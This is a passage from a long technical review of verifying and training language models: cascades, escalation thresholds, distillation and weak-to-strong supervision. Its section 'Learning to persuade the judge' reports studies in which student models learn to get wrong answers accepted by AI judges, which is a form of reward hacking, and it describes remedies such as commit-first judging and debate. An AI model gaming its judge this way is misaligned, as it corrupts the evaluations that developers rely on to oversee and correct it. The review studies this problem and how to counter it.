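Step-level checking can beat the strong model because it keeps correct steps that the strong model would have got wrong, which speculative decoding almost never does. Mao and colleagues measured the potential for this improvement by taking the share of steps for which at least one of the four drafts is right and subtracting the strong model's accuracy. Across 16 combinations of models and tasks, this difference had a correlation of 0.95 with the gain over the strong model. A developer can therefore use a labelled sample to estimate the likely gain before choosing a judge.

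Most of these tests scored each step separately, starting from a correct history. The system also completed far more full episodes than the 8-billion-parameter model in two simple grid-world tasks, where an agent's earlier mistakes affect its later steps.

### Two thresholds for whole answers

A system can also run a check that takes few resources on a complete answer, and use a better check only in doubtful cases. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* works out the best rule when the first check gives a calibrated score *W* between 0 and 1, meaning that, for example, 70% of all answers with a score of 0.7 are right.

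Let the strong check cost 1 unit, a wrongful acceptance *A* units and a wrongful rejection *R* units. For each answer, the system has three options:

- accept it, at an expected cost of *A* × (1 − *W*)
- reject it, at an expected cost of *R* × *W*
- call the strong check, at a cost of 1

Choosing the option with the lowest expected loss gives two thresholds for *W*. If *A* = 5 and *R* = 4, the system accepts when *W* is above 0.8, rejects when *W* is below 0.25, and calls the strong check for scores in between. If mistakes are only a little worse than running the strong check, the middle range disappears. With *A* = *R* = 1.5, for example, the system never calls the strong check.

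To be useful, scores must be calibrated and also be near 0 or 1 often enough that the system can skip the strong check. If 48% of all answers are right, a check that always returns 0.48 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

In practice, developers can't assume that scores are calibrated. The paper therefore includes an algorithm that starts with rough thresholds and adjusts them after each strong check to keep both error rates near chosen targets. It also sends a few randomly chosen answers to the strong check even when their scores are clear enough to accept or reject them without it, because mistakes on those answers would otherwise go undetected.

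"Strong verification" in this paper means the most trustworthy check available, such as human inspection. In the experiments, this check used the answer key. GPT-4o compared each mathematics answer with the correct one, and a program compared each move in 4×4 Sudoku puzzles with the solution. For the weaker check, DeepSeek-Chat scored GPT-4o-mini's answers or moves without the key.

| Sudoku set-up | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle |
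|---|---|---|
| Strong check on every move | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| Two thresholds, 1% error targets | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Two thresholds, 5% error targets | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| Two thresholds, 20% error targets | 36.2% | 0.76 |
| Cheap score only | 33.6% | 0 |

The thresholds removed almost half of the strong checks and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. On the hardest mathematics problems, the reduction in checks was smaller. Accuracy was 60% with 2 strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5% with 2.8. DeepSeek-Chat's scores separated right from wrong answers less well on these problems, so more scores fell between the thresholds.

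These results show how to use a reliable check sparingly. But a strong language model without an answer key would make mistakes on the answers sent to it, which are the ones that were hard to judge with the first check.

### When escalation saves money

In a cascade, the weak model answers first and the system escalates some questions to the strong model, which answers them from scratch. Let *w* be the cost of a weak answer, *k* the cost of checking it, *s* the cost of a strong answer and *e* the share of questions escalated. The cascade costs *w* + *k* + *e* × *s* per question, and the strong model alone costs *s*. The cascade is therefore cheaper when

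*e* < 1 − (*w* + *k*) / *s*.

Suppose a weak answer costs 1 unit and a strong answer costs 10.

| How the system checks the weak answer | Cost of the check | Saves money if it escalates fewer than |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model's own token probabilities | 0 | 90% |
| Small judge model | 1 | 80% |
| Short verdict from the strong model | 4 | 50% |
| Strong model solves the question to check it | 10 | never |

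The third row is realistic, because in Zhou and colleagues' case study a GPT-4o verdict used 40% as many tokens as a GPT-4o answer. In the last row, the strong model checks the answer by solving the problem itself, so it has already done the work the cascade was meant to avoid.

A cascade can also be less accurate than the strong model alone. The made-up verifier from the beginning accepted 36 of 40 correct answers and 12 of 60 wrong ones, so the system would escalate the other 52 questions. Suppose the strong model alone gets 75 of the 100 questions right, including 35 of the 40 that the weak model gets right. If the verifier's mistakes don't depend on which questions the strong model can solve, the cascade gets 71.5 right on average. Among the 48 accepted answers, it gains 4.5 correct answers that the strong model would have missed and loses 8 that the strong model would have gotten right.

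If a small judge gives the verdicts, this cascade uses 7.2 units per question, 28% less than calling the strong model for every question, but it is 3.5 points less accurate. If the strong model gives the verdicts at 4 units each, the cascade uses 10.2 units, slightly more than calling the strong model every time, and is still less accurate.

Mao and colleagues apply the same condition to step-level systems, with time in place of money, so drafting and judging must take less time than the target would need for the steps it no longer writes. When the target was Gemma-3-27B, a large model from another family, their system was faster and more accurate than the target on all three sets of agent tasks.

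### Deciding which questions to escalate

Many cascades rely on the weak model's own uncertainty instead of a separate verifier. In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) drew ten answers from a small model and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. On GSM8K, this measure was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one 87% of the time. Using it to choose which questions to escalate gave accuracy up to nine points higher than escalating the same number at random.

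But ten samples are expensive. If one large-model answer costs as much as 12 small-model answers, the cascade saves money only when it escalates fewer than about 17% of questions (1 − 10/12). A cost model that treats the ten samples as one unit would not show this limit.

Pishehvar and colleagues also found that a signal that seems good may only measure how hard a question looks. On artificial arithmetic problems, a rule that counted digits and operations worked as well as the ten samples. Difficulty is a poor guide to whether escalation helps, because the small model already gets easy questions right and both models fail on the hardest ones. Escalation helps mainly on questions of medium difficulty.

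This also limits the value of longer cascades. In *Is Escalation Worth It?*, Bouchard (2026) tested eight models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and MiniMax-M2.7, on five benchmarks. On average, cascades of two models were 2.1 to 8.2 points more accurate than the best single model available for the same budget. Allowing more than two models brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons, and the largest gain was 0.43 points. In simulations, a third model helped on four benchmarks if the confidence score reflected only whether the current model was right. The benefit disappeared if the score also reflected difficulty shared by all the models, because the system then escalated many questions that the later models also got wrong.

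The confidence scores in this study came with the weak model's answer and required no extra calls. Bouchard left out language-model judges because they do require extra calls, so the gains don't directly apply to a cascade with a separate verifier.

A confidence threshold also works badly if the confidence is poorly calibrated. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) tested cascades for scoring students' work with small and large models from three developers. Costs fell by 76% with Claude models, 49% with GPT models and 81% with Gemini models. The Gemini cascade saved the most but performed clearly worse than the large Gemini model alone, because the small model's confidence was a poor indicator of whether it was right.

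*Conformal Cascade* (2026) replaces the raw threshold with a set of possible answers, built to contain the right one with a chosen probability. If the set contains a single answer, the system returns it. Otherwise, it escalates to the stronger model. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) moves the decision earlier. The weaker model estimates its chance of success as it works, and hands over to the stronger model if the estimate falls too low.

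### Judges that call a stronger judge

The same approach can reduce how often verification needs a strong model. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) starts with a weaker judge and moves to stronger ones until a judge is confident enough, with a guarantee on how often the accepted verdicts agree with people. The confidence thresholds have to be set using labelled data. In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026), a simple rule treated GPT-4's stated confidence as accurate, with a target of 85% agreement with people. It missed that target in every run on two of the four datasets.

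*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested a current version in September 2026, with JEV as the cheap judge and GPT-6 Astra as the strong one. JEV cost 4 cents per 1,000 judgements and GPT-6 about $12. JEV came within three points of GPT-6 when the verdict could be read directly from the text, as when checking an answer against supplied evidence. It fell behind by 7 to 28 points when the judge had to work something out, as in mathematics, code and logic puzzles.

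The researchers set the confidence threshold in advance and tested the system on picking the better response in each of 1,610 new pairs. It escalated 31% of the pairs to GPT-6 and was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, for 41% of the fee. The fee was higher than you would expect from the escalation rate alone, probably because GPT-6 takes longer to judge the harder pairs. A developer who uses the average cost of a strong answer in the break-even formula may therefore overestimate the saving.

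On two new sets of tasks where JEV trailed GPT-6 by 14 points, the system matched GPT-6's accuracy but escalated 74% of the pairs, so it saved only a quarter of the fee. Li and colleagues set the thresholds using 100 labelled examples per task and a cautious rule that allowed for sampling error. In their earlier data, such a rule cut the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy from about 45% to about 5%.

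Escalating only when the weaker judge is unsure can't correct its confident errors. JEV's confidence was less reliable when the wrong response was written more elaborately. On long prose without a reference text, all the language-model judges were close to guessing but still confident, so escalating to a stronger judge would have helped little.

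## Training the weak model on the strong model's verdicts

Selecting, revising and escalating answers all leave the weak model unchanged, so a developer needs the strong model again for every new batch of questions. Developers can instead use the verdicts to train the weak model, so that it eventually answers better on its own. The weak model is then the student and the strong model its teacher:

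1. The student writes one or more answers to each training question.
2. The teacher marks the answers without an answer key.
3. A training algorithm adjusts the student's parameters so that answers with good marks become more likely.
4. The updated student writes new answers, and the loop starts again.

### Four ways to train on marks

Copying the teacher's answers (supervised fine-tuning) is the standard form of distillation and involves no marking. If *S*(*y*) is the probability that the student writes the answer *y*, training minimises

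−log *S*(*y*), averaged over the teacher's answers.

Fine-tuning on accepted answers uses the same formula, but the student generates the answers and the teacher only filters them. Rejected answers have no effect.

Preference training also learns from the worse answers. The teacher compares two answers and picks the better one, *b*, over the worse one, *w*. A popular version, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises

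−log σ(β × [log(*S*(*b*) / *S*₀(*b*)) − log(*S*(*w*) / *S*₀(*w*))]).

Here *S*₀ is the student before this training, and σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one.

In reinforcement learning, the teacher gives each answer a score, *r*. Training maximises

average of *r*(*y*) − β × KL(*S*, *S*₀),

where the average is over the student's own answers. The KL divergence measures how far the student's probabilities have moved from where they started, and β sets the penalty for moving. When a language model supplies the scores or preferences, researchers speak of reinforcement learning from AI feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) names Constitutional AI as an influential early example. In that method, a model first revised its answers according to written principles, and an AI evaluator then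 chose between pairs of answers.

On-policy distillation gives every token a mark:

mark = log *T*(token) − log *S*(token),

where *T* is the teacher's probability for the token, given everything the student has written so far. Suppose the student ends its list of primes at 29 with a probability of 0.9, while the teacher would end it there with a probability of 0.1. The mark for stopping is log(0.1 / 0.9), or −2.2, so training makes the student less likely to stop and more likely to continue to 31. Maximising the average mark minimises the "reverse" KL divergence, KL(*S*, *T*), which is zero only when the two models give identical probabilities.

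| Method | Who writes the text | What the strong model supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the teacher | Teacher | Complete answers |
| Fine-tuning on accepted answers | Student | A verdict on each answer |
| Preference training | Usually the student | A choice between two answers |
| Reinforcement learning | Student | A score for each answer |
| On-policy distillation | Student | A probability for each token |

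The teacher can score a whole answer in a single pass, as the target model does in speculative decoding. But the method needs the teacher's token probabilities, so it doesn't work with a commercial model that returns only text. The two models also normally have to use the same tokenizer, so they often come from the same family. A teacher from the student's family may give high scores to errors that they share.

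### When the student is almost never right

If a student answers a question correctly 2% of the time, the chance that 16 samples contain no correct answer is 0.98¹⁶, or 72%. In that case a perfect verifier rejects all 16, which leaves no accepted answer to train on and no pair of accepted and rejected answers to rank. Reinforcement learning also has no correct answer to reinforce. GRPO, a common method, compares each answer's score with the average for the same question, so it learns nothing from 16 equal scores.

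An imperfect verifier does accept some answers, but most of them are wrong. The made-up verifier from the beginning accepted 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. It would accept about 3.4 of the 16 samples on average, and 92% of those would be wrong.

*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the limit with a simulation of 100 possible responses ranked by quality. The student's responses centre on the 40th percentile and the teacher's on the 80th. Training the student on 500,000 ranked pairs of its own responses improved it, but training it to copy the teacher's responses worked better, because the pairs contained no high-quality responses to reinforce. Feedback might work better than copying if the student sometimes wrote better responses than the teacher.

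*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) finds that preference training can work even when the preferred response is weak, because the student learns from the difference between the preferred and rejected responses. When both answers are wrong, the teacher has to rank them, because marking both "incorrect" gives the student no difference to learn from.

Marking individual tokens avoids much of the problem. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the student gets each one right 68% of the time. It gets the whole solution right only about 2% of the time, but almost every attempt contains some correct steps, and the teacher can mark those separately from the wrong ones.

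In an example from Thinking Machines, the question is how many ice cubes remain in a frying pan, and the answer is zero because they melt. The student, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, treated the question as pure arithmetic. The teacher, a model with 235 billion parameters, gave the worst marks to tokens that began misleading phrases. It didn't penalise the wrong final answer, because that followed predictably from the preceding text. A token's mark therefore reflects what the teacher would have written at that point rather than whether the answer is right.

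When the teacher grades only the tokens the student wrote, the student must sometimes write the better token to learn it. Developers therefore often start by training the student to copy the teacher's answers, which can teach it to write things it never wrote before. This first stage also helps reinforcement learning. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), reinforcement learning alone raised a model's score on CL-bench, a set of tasks graded against detailed criteria, from 13.7 to 16.9. Copying a teacher's answers raised it to 22.8, and reinforcement learning after that raised it to 24.6. Reinforcement learning probably reached a higher score after copying because the student could by then meet most of a task's criteria some of the time.

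### Was GPT-4's feedback better than its answers?

Around 2023, many developers of open chatbots first trained their models to imitate answers written by GPT-3.5 and then trained them on GPT-4's preferences. The second stage clearly improved the models. Sharma and colleagues asked whether the improvement came from the feedback itself or from the switch from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, a better model.

They trained base models from the Llama, Mistral, Yi and DeepSeek families on prompts from ShareGPT, a popular collection of chatbot conversations. Each model went through three kinds of training:

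- copying GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts
- copying GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then DPO on GPT-4's preferences for the rest
- copying GPT-4's answers to all the prompts

The score was the share of 805 instructions on which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to one from an older OpenAI model. Training on GPT-3.5's answers and then on GPT-4's feedback could raise this share by more than 10 percentage points over training on GPT-3.5's answers alone, although Llama-7B gained much less. But for every base model, training on GPT-4's answers without any feedback worked at least as well. Adding GPT-4's feedback after that improved the score little or not at all. The pattern was the same with Claude in place of GPT-4.

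The comparison favoured feedback because the same model gave the preferences and the final scores, and because each training pair included an answer from the teacher, which worked better than pairing two of the student's answers.

Sharma and colleagues conclude that feedback clearly beats copying only when the base model is strong enough and the model giving the feedback is better than the one that wrote the answers to copy. The exploration limit explains part of this, but probably not all. When the researchers swapped two students' preference data, the choice of base model mattered far more than which student had written the answers. Llama-7B scored 47.6% with Mistral-7B's data and 45.0% with its own, while Mistral-7B scored 68.5% with Llama-7B's data and 71.1% with its own.

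The study measured GPT-4's preferences among chat responses, not their correctness, and its students never wrote new answers to be graded after preference training began. Later evidence on open-ended tasks is mixed. In *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks via Rubric-based Self-play on Pre-training Text* (2026), a model improved by grading its own answers. Using a stronger model as the grader made little difference, while copying the stronger model's best answers worked slightly better. However, the training used only answers with extreme scores, and a method that used every score might have gained more from a better grader.

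*RLSR* (2025) found more benefit in the second stage. It first trained models to copy example answers, then used the same answers as the basis for a reward in reinforcement learning. For all three models tested, with up to 32 billion parameters, adding reinforcement learning improved open-ended responses over copying alone. A second stage can therefore help even without feedback from a better model.

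### Distillation compared with reinforcement learning

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning from the same starting point, an 8-billion-parameter model that had already copied a teacher's answers. These are the results on AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems:

| Further training | Accuracy | Problems solved at least once in 64 attempts | GPU hours |
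|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 90.0% | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 90.0% | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 93.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation gave higher accuracy with a tenth of the computation. The report also takes the third column as evidence that distillation expands what the student can solve, but the increase from 90.0% to 93.3% reflects only one more problem solved.

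Thinking Machines obtained a similar result with Qwen3-8B-Base. After copying the teacher's answers to 400,000 prompts, the model scored 60% on AIME 2024, and about 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised this to 70%. Extrapolating from a trend, Thinking Machines estimated that reaching 70% by copying alone would take 2 million prompts and 9 to 30 times as much computation, depending on whether the total includes generating the teacher's answers.

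In another experiment, Thinking Machines trained the base model with reinforcement learning and then used the trained model to teach the original base model. The student matched its teacher in 7 to 10 times fewer steps than the reinforcement learning had taken. Distillation saves this computation only when a suitable teacher already exists.

The advantage also appears with smaller students. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), a variant of on-policy distillation raised Qwen3-1.7B from 10% to above 41% on AIME 2024 within 150 updates, while GRPO reached about 25%. Ordinary on-policy distillation was less dependable. On a set of logic puzzles, a student trained with it improved at first, but its performance then collapsed and never caught up with the teacher's.

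In distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, the teacher can supply knowledge the student lacks. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared two models built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The model trained with reinforcement learning solved only problems the base model could already solve given enough attempts, while the model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning solved more problems than the base model at every number of attempts.

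*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) attributed this difference to new knowledge. In its experiment, a student copied a teacher's answers only on questions it could already sometimes get right. The student became more accurate, but the range of problems it could solve hardly changed. A public DeepSeek model that had copied a reported 800,000 answers, without this restriction, improved in both accuracy and range. Much of what distillation adds is therefore capability transferred from the teacher, and the paper calls a direct comparison with reinforcement learning "apples-to-oranges".

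Some of the benefit attributed to student-written text may also come from the teacher's detailed feedback on each token. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) used Llama-3.1-8B teachers to train Llama-3.2-1B on medical, scientific and arithmetic questions. The teacher always supplied its probabilities for every possible token, but the student wrote the text in some runs and the teacher wrote it in others. The best average accuracy was 72% with student-written text and 73% with teacher-written text.

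How training compared the two models' probabilities mattered more. Forward KL, KL(*T*, *S*), penalises the student for giving low probability to tokens that the teacher favours, and gave 71–73% in every setting. Reverse KL, the usual choice for on-policy distillation, gave between 35% and 72%. Student-written text helped on harder versions of the arithmetic puzzles. For ordinary questions, the results from Piskorz and colleagues give developers good reason to try reusing one set of teacher answers before generating new student answers throughout training.

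### A stronger teacher can teach less

In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter student separately with two teachers of similar accuracy in mathematics. One teacher, JustRL-1.5B, was a version of the student after further reinforcement learning, and the student closed more than 80% of the gap to it. The other, R1-Distill-7B, was slightly more accurate and came from the student's own training pipeline, but the student didn't improve at all with it. The researchers conclude that a teacher needs a style of reasoning similar to the student's and something new to teach.

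*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also found that the most capable teacher was the least effective. It argues that a teacher's marks have to favour the student's correct answers over its wrong ones. That may be necessary but isn't sufficient, because in the experiment by Li and colleagues, the failing teacher's average marks separated correct from wrong answers (AUROC 0.75) as well as the successful teacher's did (0.73).

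When a weak model learns by copying a teacher's answers, a stronger teacher can produce a worse student. *Learning to Learn from Context* trained students on different teachers' answers and then tested them on the same questions. The strongest teacher, Kimi-K3, scored 27.0, but its student scored 19.7, the lowest of all the students. The best student scored 22.8 after training on answers from a teacher that scored 23.9.

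A mismatch in style is easier to fix than a lack of new knowledge. Li and colleagues found that a student ended up more accurate if it copied 200,000 of its teacher's answers before on-policy distillation. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) improved the marks by comparing the teacher with its version from before reinforcement learning, though few developers have access to such a version.

The teacher's marks also become less reliable in long answers, because the student's text becomes less like what the teacher would write. Li and colleagues cut off students' solutions at various points and had the teacher finish them. The teacher's advantage over the student was 37 percentage points when the cut came after 1,000 tokens, but only 2 points when it came after 16,000. Training worked best with answers capped at 3,000 or 7,000 tokens, and became unstable with caps of 10,000 or more.

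### Learning to persuade the judge

A student trained on verdicts learns to write whatever the judge accepts, whether or not it is correct. Chenyu Zhou measured this with Qwen3-4B as both student and judge. The model answered GSM8K problems, judged its own answers, and was then trained with DPO to prefer the ones it had accepted. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed near 20%. Accuracy was this low because the required answer format suppressed the model's reasoning.

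This was self-judging, but larger judges were fooled too. The table shows how many of the student's wrong answers each judge accepted:

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the student itself | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 44% | 55% |

The students' errors had become more convincing, even to judges that had played no part in the training. When Zhou replaced the judge with the answer key and changed nothing else, accuracy rose by 3 points and the judge did not become more lenient.

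The room for this kind of exploitation depends on the student's accuracy, *a*:

acceptance rate − accuracy = (1 − *a*) × false positive rate − *a* × (1 − TPR) ≤ 1 − *a*.

When the model was 21% accurate, the difference could be at most 79 points, and training brought it to 74. When the model could reason at length and was 84% accurate, the difference could be at most 16 points and reached only 9. Weak students can gain the most from a judge's mistakes because they have more wrong answers for the judge to accept.

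Requiring three judges to agree during training made things worse. The student learned to satisfy all three at once, and the share of its wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not used in training, rose from 56% to 85%.

The remedy that prevented exploitation was a version of commit-first judging in which the judge never sees the student's answer. Across three training runs, this judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the student's accuracy barely changed.

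The benefit of having the judge commit to its own solution first also depends on whether the judge can solve the questions, as in Gozel's test. Zhou had judges pick the best of 16 programs from Qwen3-1.7B. When Qwen3-1.7B was also the judge, committing first widened the gap between its approval rate and the programs' true success rate from 59 to 64 points. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, committing first narrowed the gap from 38 to 23 points. A strong judge therefore helps against exploitation, as long as it solves the problem independently.

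Another remedy is to add a critic. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on mathematics with a weaker judge. When the judge read only the model's solutions, rewards kept rising after accuracy had begun to fall. When the model also played a critic that argued against each solution before the verdict, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The best accuracy with the critic was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% with an answer key. The critic had to be limited to 150 words because in early trials it won nearly every argument by writing more.

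Kenton and colleagues also found that students exploited an even weaker judge sooner. A stronger judge should therefore take longer to exploit, but the results with Qwen3-14B show that a larger model can still be exploited.

A student's explanations can mislead a judge even when the student isn't trying to deceive it. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), 14 models judged answers to questions that involved images. Adding an ordinary explanation to a wrong answer lowered the judges' rejection rate by 12.7 percentage points on average, about as much as deliberate persuasion did (12.5). Two proprietary judges, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rejected more wrong answers when the answers came with explanations. These two look like better choices for training, but the study didn't test whether they would stay reliable while a student trained on their verdicts.

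On-policy distillation is less vulnerable to this problem, because the student's text scores well only if the teacher would probably write it. The student can still learn the teacher's mistakes.

### Teaching a small model to check

A strong model can also teach a weak one to be a verifier. *T1* (Kang, Jeong and Cho, 2025) had small models write solutions and a larger teacher model write out its checks of them. The small models then trained on those checks by minimising −log *S*(*z*), where *S*(*z*) is the probability that the small model assigns to the teacher's check *z*, given the question and the solution.

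The trained verifiers still struggled with calculations and facts. A small verifier might confirm that "237 + 321 = 556" and accept the answer, although the sum is 558. In a preliminary test, Llama-3.2-1B became less accurate at checking sums as the number of terms grew, but having it write and run code largely prevented the decline.

Kang and colleagues therefore split verification into two stages. The small model first writes code to test the calculations, so it only has to specify what to compute. It discards solutions that fail, and a distilled verifier then scores the rest for their overall logic. On MATH500, Llama-3.2-1B with up to 64 solutions to choose from outperformed Llama-3.1-8B answering once.

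The teacher doesn't have to be a larger model. A model that can't find the error in a solution can often do so when it also sees a correct one. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, used this to make one model both teacher and student. The teacher checks an answer with the reference solution in view, and the student learns to write the same verdict and criticism without it. Training minimises

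*D*(student's check, teacher's check) + λ × (loss from wrong verdicts),

where *D* is a symmetric relative of the KL divergence and λ sets the weight of the second part. The student writes its own checks during training, as in on-policy distillation. Copying the teacher's written checks did not work here, unlike in the comparison by Piskorz and colleagues, where teacher-written text did equally well. The difference may come from the task or from the denser marks in that comparison.

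Wu and Raghunathan tested the verifier in a revision loop of up to 20 rounds, on mathematics problems that Qwen3-8B rarely solved. Qwen3-8B scored 20.6% with an untrained copy of itself as the verifier, 27.4% with the trained version, and 26.4% with a trained verifier half its size. Qwen3-32B scored 17.8% alone, but it answered each problem only once, so the comparison doesn't show that the smaller pair uses less compute.

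The trained verifier also helped with the exploration limit. Wu and Raghunathan took a version of Qwen3-8B that no longer improved with ordinary reinforcement learning and trained it inside the revision loop. There, the verifier's criticism could lead the model to correct answers that it seldom found alone. An answer key scored the revised answers, so the verifier's approval did not count towards the reward.

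The model's first answers improved too, even without a verifier. Their average accuracy on two sets of hard problems rose from 23.7% to 31.2%, while the same amount of extra ordinary training brought no gain. But training with the model's own criticism raised accuracy to 29.8%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the better verifier.

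## How this relates to weak models supervising strong ones

The uses of verification described so far all depend on a checker that is more accurate than the model it checks. The most capable model has no such checker, and people won't have one either if they come to rely on systems that outperform them at the task. Weak-to-strong supervision starts from this situation and uses the weaker model to supervise the stronger one.

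| | Strong model checks a weak one | Weak model supervises a strong one |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the signal | The stronger model, as verdicts, scores, criticism or answers | The weaker model, usually as labels on training questions |
| Who improves | The weak model, or the system around it | The strong model |
| What limits the result | Errors the verifier misses, and what the weak model can write | Supervisor errors that the strong model copies |
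| Baseline to beat | The strong model answering alone | The weak supervisor, with correct labels as the ceiling |
| Question it answers | How can developers get better answers from a cheap model? | Can people bring out abilities that they can't fully judge? |

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, by Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI, explains why researchers study weak models supervising strong ones. Developers train chatbots by having people rate the outputs and reinforcing the ones with high ratings. That works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. But if a model writes a million lines of complicated code, people may be unable to tell whether the code follows their instructions, whether it is safe to run, or whether the model describes it honestly.

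Researchers can't yet experiment on systems that surpass people at everything, so Burns and colleagues had a small model stand in for people and a large one for the future system.

### The 2023 experiment

Burns and colleagues followed three steps for each task:

1. They trained a small model on correct labels. This was the weak supervisor.
2. The supervisor labelled new questions, and a much larger model, the student, trained on those labels, mistakes included.
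3. For comparison, they trained the same large model on correct labels. Its accuracy was the ceiling.

They then calculated the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor gets 60% of test questions right, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the student has recovered 15 of 30 points and the PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 1 means that the weak labels worked as well as correct ones, and a negative PGR means that the student did worse than its supervisor. The PGR alone is a poor guide to accuracy. A student at 89%, with a supervisor at 88% and a ceiling of 90%, also has a PGR of 0.5, but a one-point error in measuring the student's accuracy would change that to 0 or 1.

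The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much computation in training as the smallest. The results varied greatly by task:

| Task | PGR from plain training on weak labels | What raised it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | A "confidence loss" |
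| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, above 40% for some close pairs | Training through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which chatbot response people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | First training on the conversations without the ratings |

The confidence loss trains the student partly on its own predictions, so the student can learn to disagree with its supervisor. Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 30% chance of being true and the student gives it 90%. Plain training moves the student's estimate towards 30%. The confidence loss rounds the student's estimate to 100% and averages it with the supervisor's, so the target becomes 65% and the student still classifies the statement as true. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It helped less, or did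 harm, when the two models were close in size.

The weakest result is on predicting human preferences. This is the task closest to how developers train chatbots, since models that predict human preferences supply the reward in that training. Burns and colleagues concluded that the usual training methods may work poorly on superhuman models without further research.

### Why a student can do better than its labels

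Real supervisors make both random errors and errors that follow a rule. If a supervisor mislabels a random 25% of the training questions, no rule predicts which labels are wrong. The correct rule therefore fits the labels best, and a capable student can learn it and approach 100% accuracy. If the supervisor instead mislabels every question that contains a negation, the errors follow a simple rule, and the student can learn to make the same errors.

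Pretraining may also have given the student an internal representation of the difference between right and wrong answers, in which case the weak labels only have to bring out an existing ability. Burns and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read the answer from a large model's internal activations. The classifier was right 72% of the time before the model was trained on weak labels and 78% afterward, compared with 82% for a model fully trained on correct labels. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model, weak labels bring out a feature the student already has without erasing what it has learned about other tasks.

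*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses a case in which the student learns something its supervisor can't represent. The paper's mathematical data resemble animal pictures, each containing an easy clue (a face), a hard clue (a tail) or both. The weak model can use only faces, so it guesses on pictures that show only a tail. The face lets it label pictures with both clues mostly correctly, and the student can learn from those labels what the tail means. The student then classifies the tail-only pictures correctly, including many that its supervisor mislabelled.

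With plenty of data, this correction happens early in training. The student's test error can be almost zero while its predictions still differ from some of its training labels. If training continues until the student fits every label, its test error rises nearly to the supervisor's.

The 2023 experiment showed the same danger, because the students copied some of their supervisor's errors. A student that had learned only the truth would have agreed with the supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor was right, but these students agreed noticeably more often. They began to overfit to the errors before finishing one pass through the data. Larger students copied fewer errors, which is encouraging.

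But Burns and colleagues warn that future models may copy more of their supervisors' mistakes. Such models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so imitating a human supervisor's mistakes would be an easy way to fit the labels. Their student models may also have seen similar questions during pretraining, which would make the right answers easier to bring out. To test this, they used AlexNet, an early image classifier, to supervise larger vision models that had learned from images without labels. The PGR was still about 40–60%.

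### Unfamiliar data and the choice of supervisor

In these experiments, the supervisor labelled the same kind of data it had trained on. People supervising a superhuman system would often face unfamiliar material, which they may misjudge. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training supervisors on ordinary photographs and having them label distorted ones. The student was less accurate than its supervisor for 11 of 19 kinds of distortion.

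Their remedy, RAVEN, uses several weak supervisors and learns how much weight to give each one. The student first trains only on examples that all the supervisors label the same way. Training then alternates between updating the student and shifting weight towards the supervisors whose labels fit the student's predictions. On unfamiliar data, RAVEN beat the best alternative by 55% on images, 57% on text classification and 33% on preference training. It usually gave the most weight to the most accurate supervisor, even though it had no correct labels to check them against.

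The method depends on the supervisors making different mistakes. If they all mislabel the same examples in the same way, the student learns those errors in the first stage.

Even the most accurate supervisor may not be the best choice. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, proved this for students that learn a linear function of fixed features. In the simplest case,

student's error = *A* + the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent,

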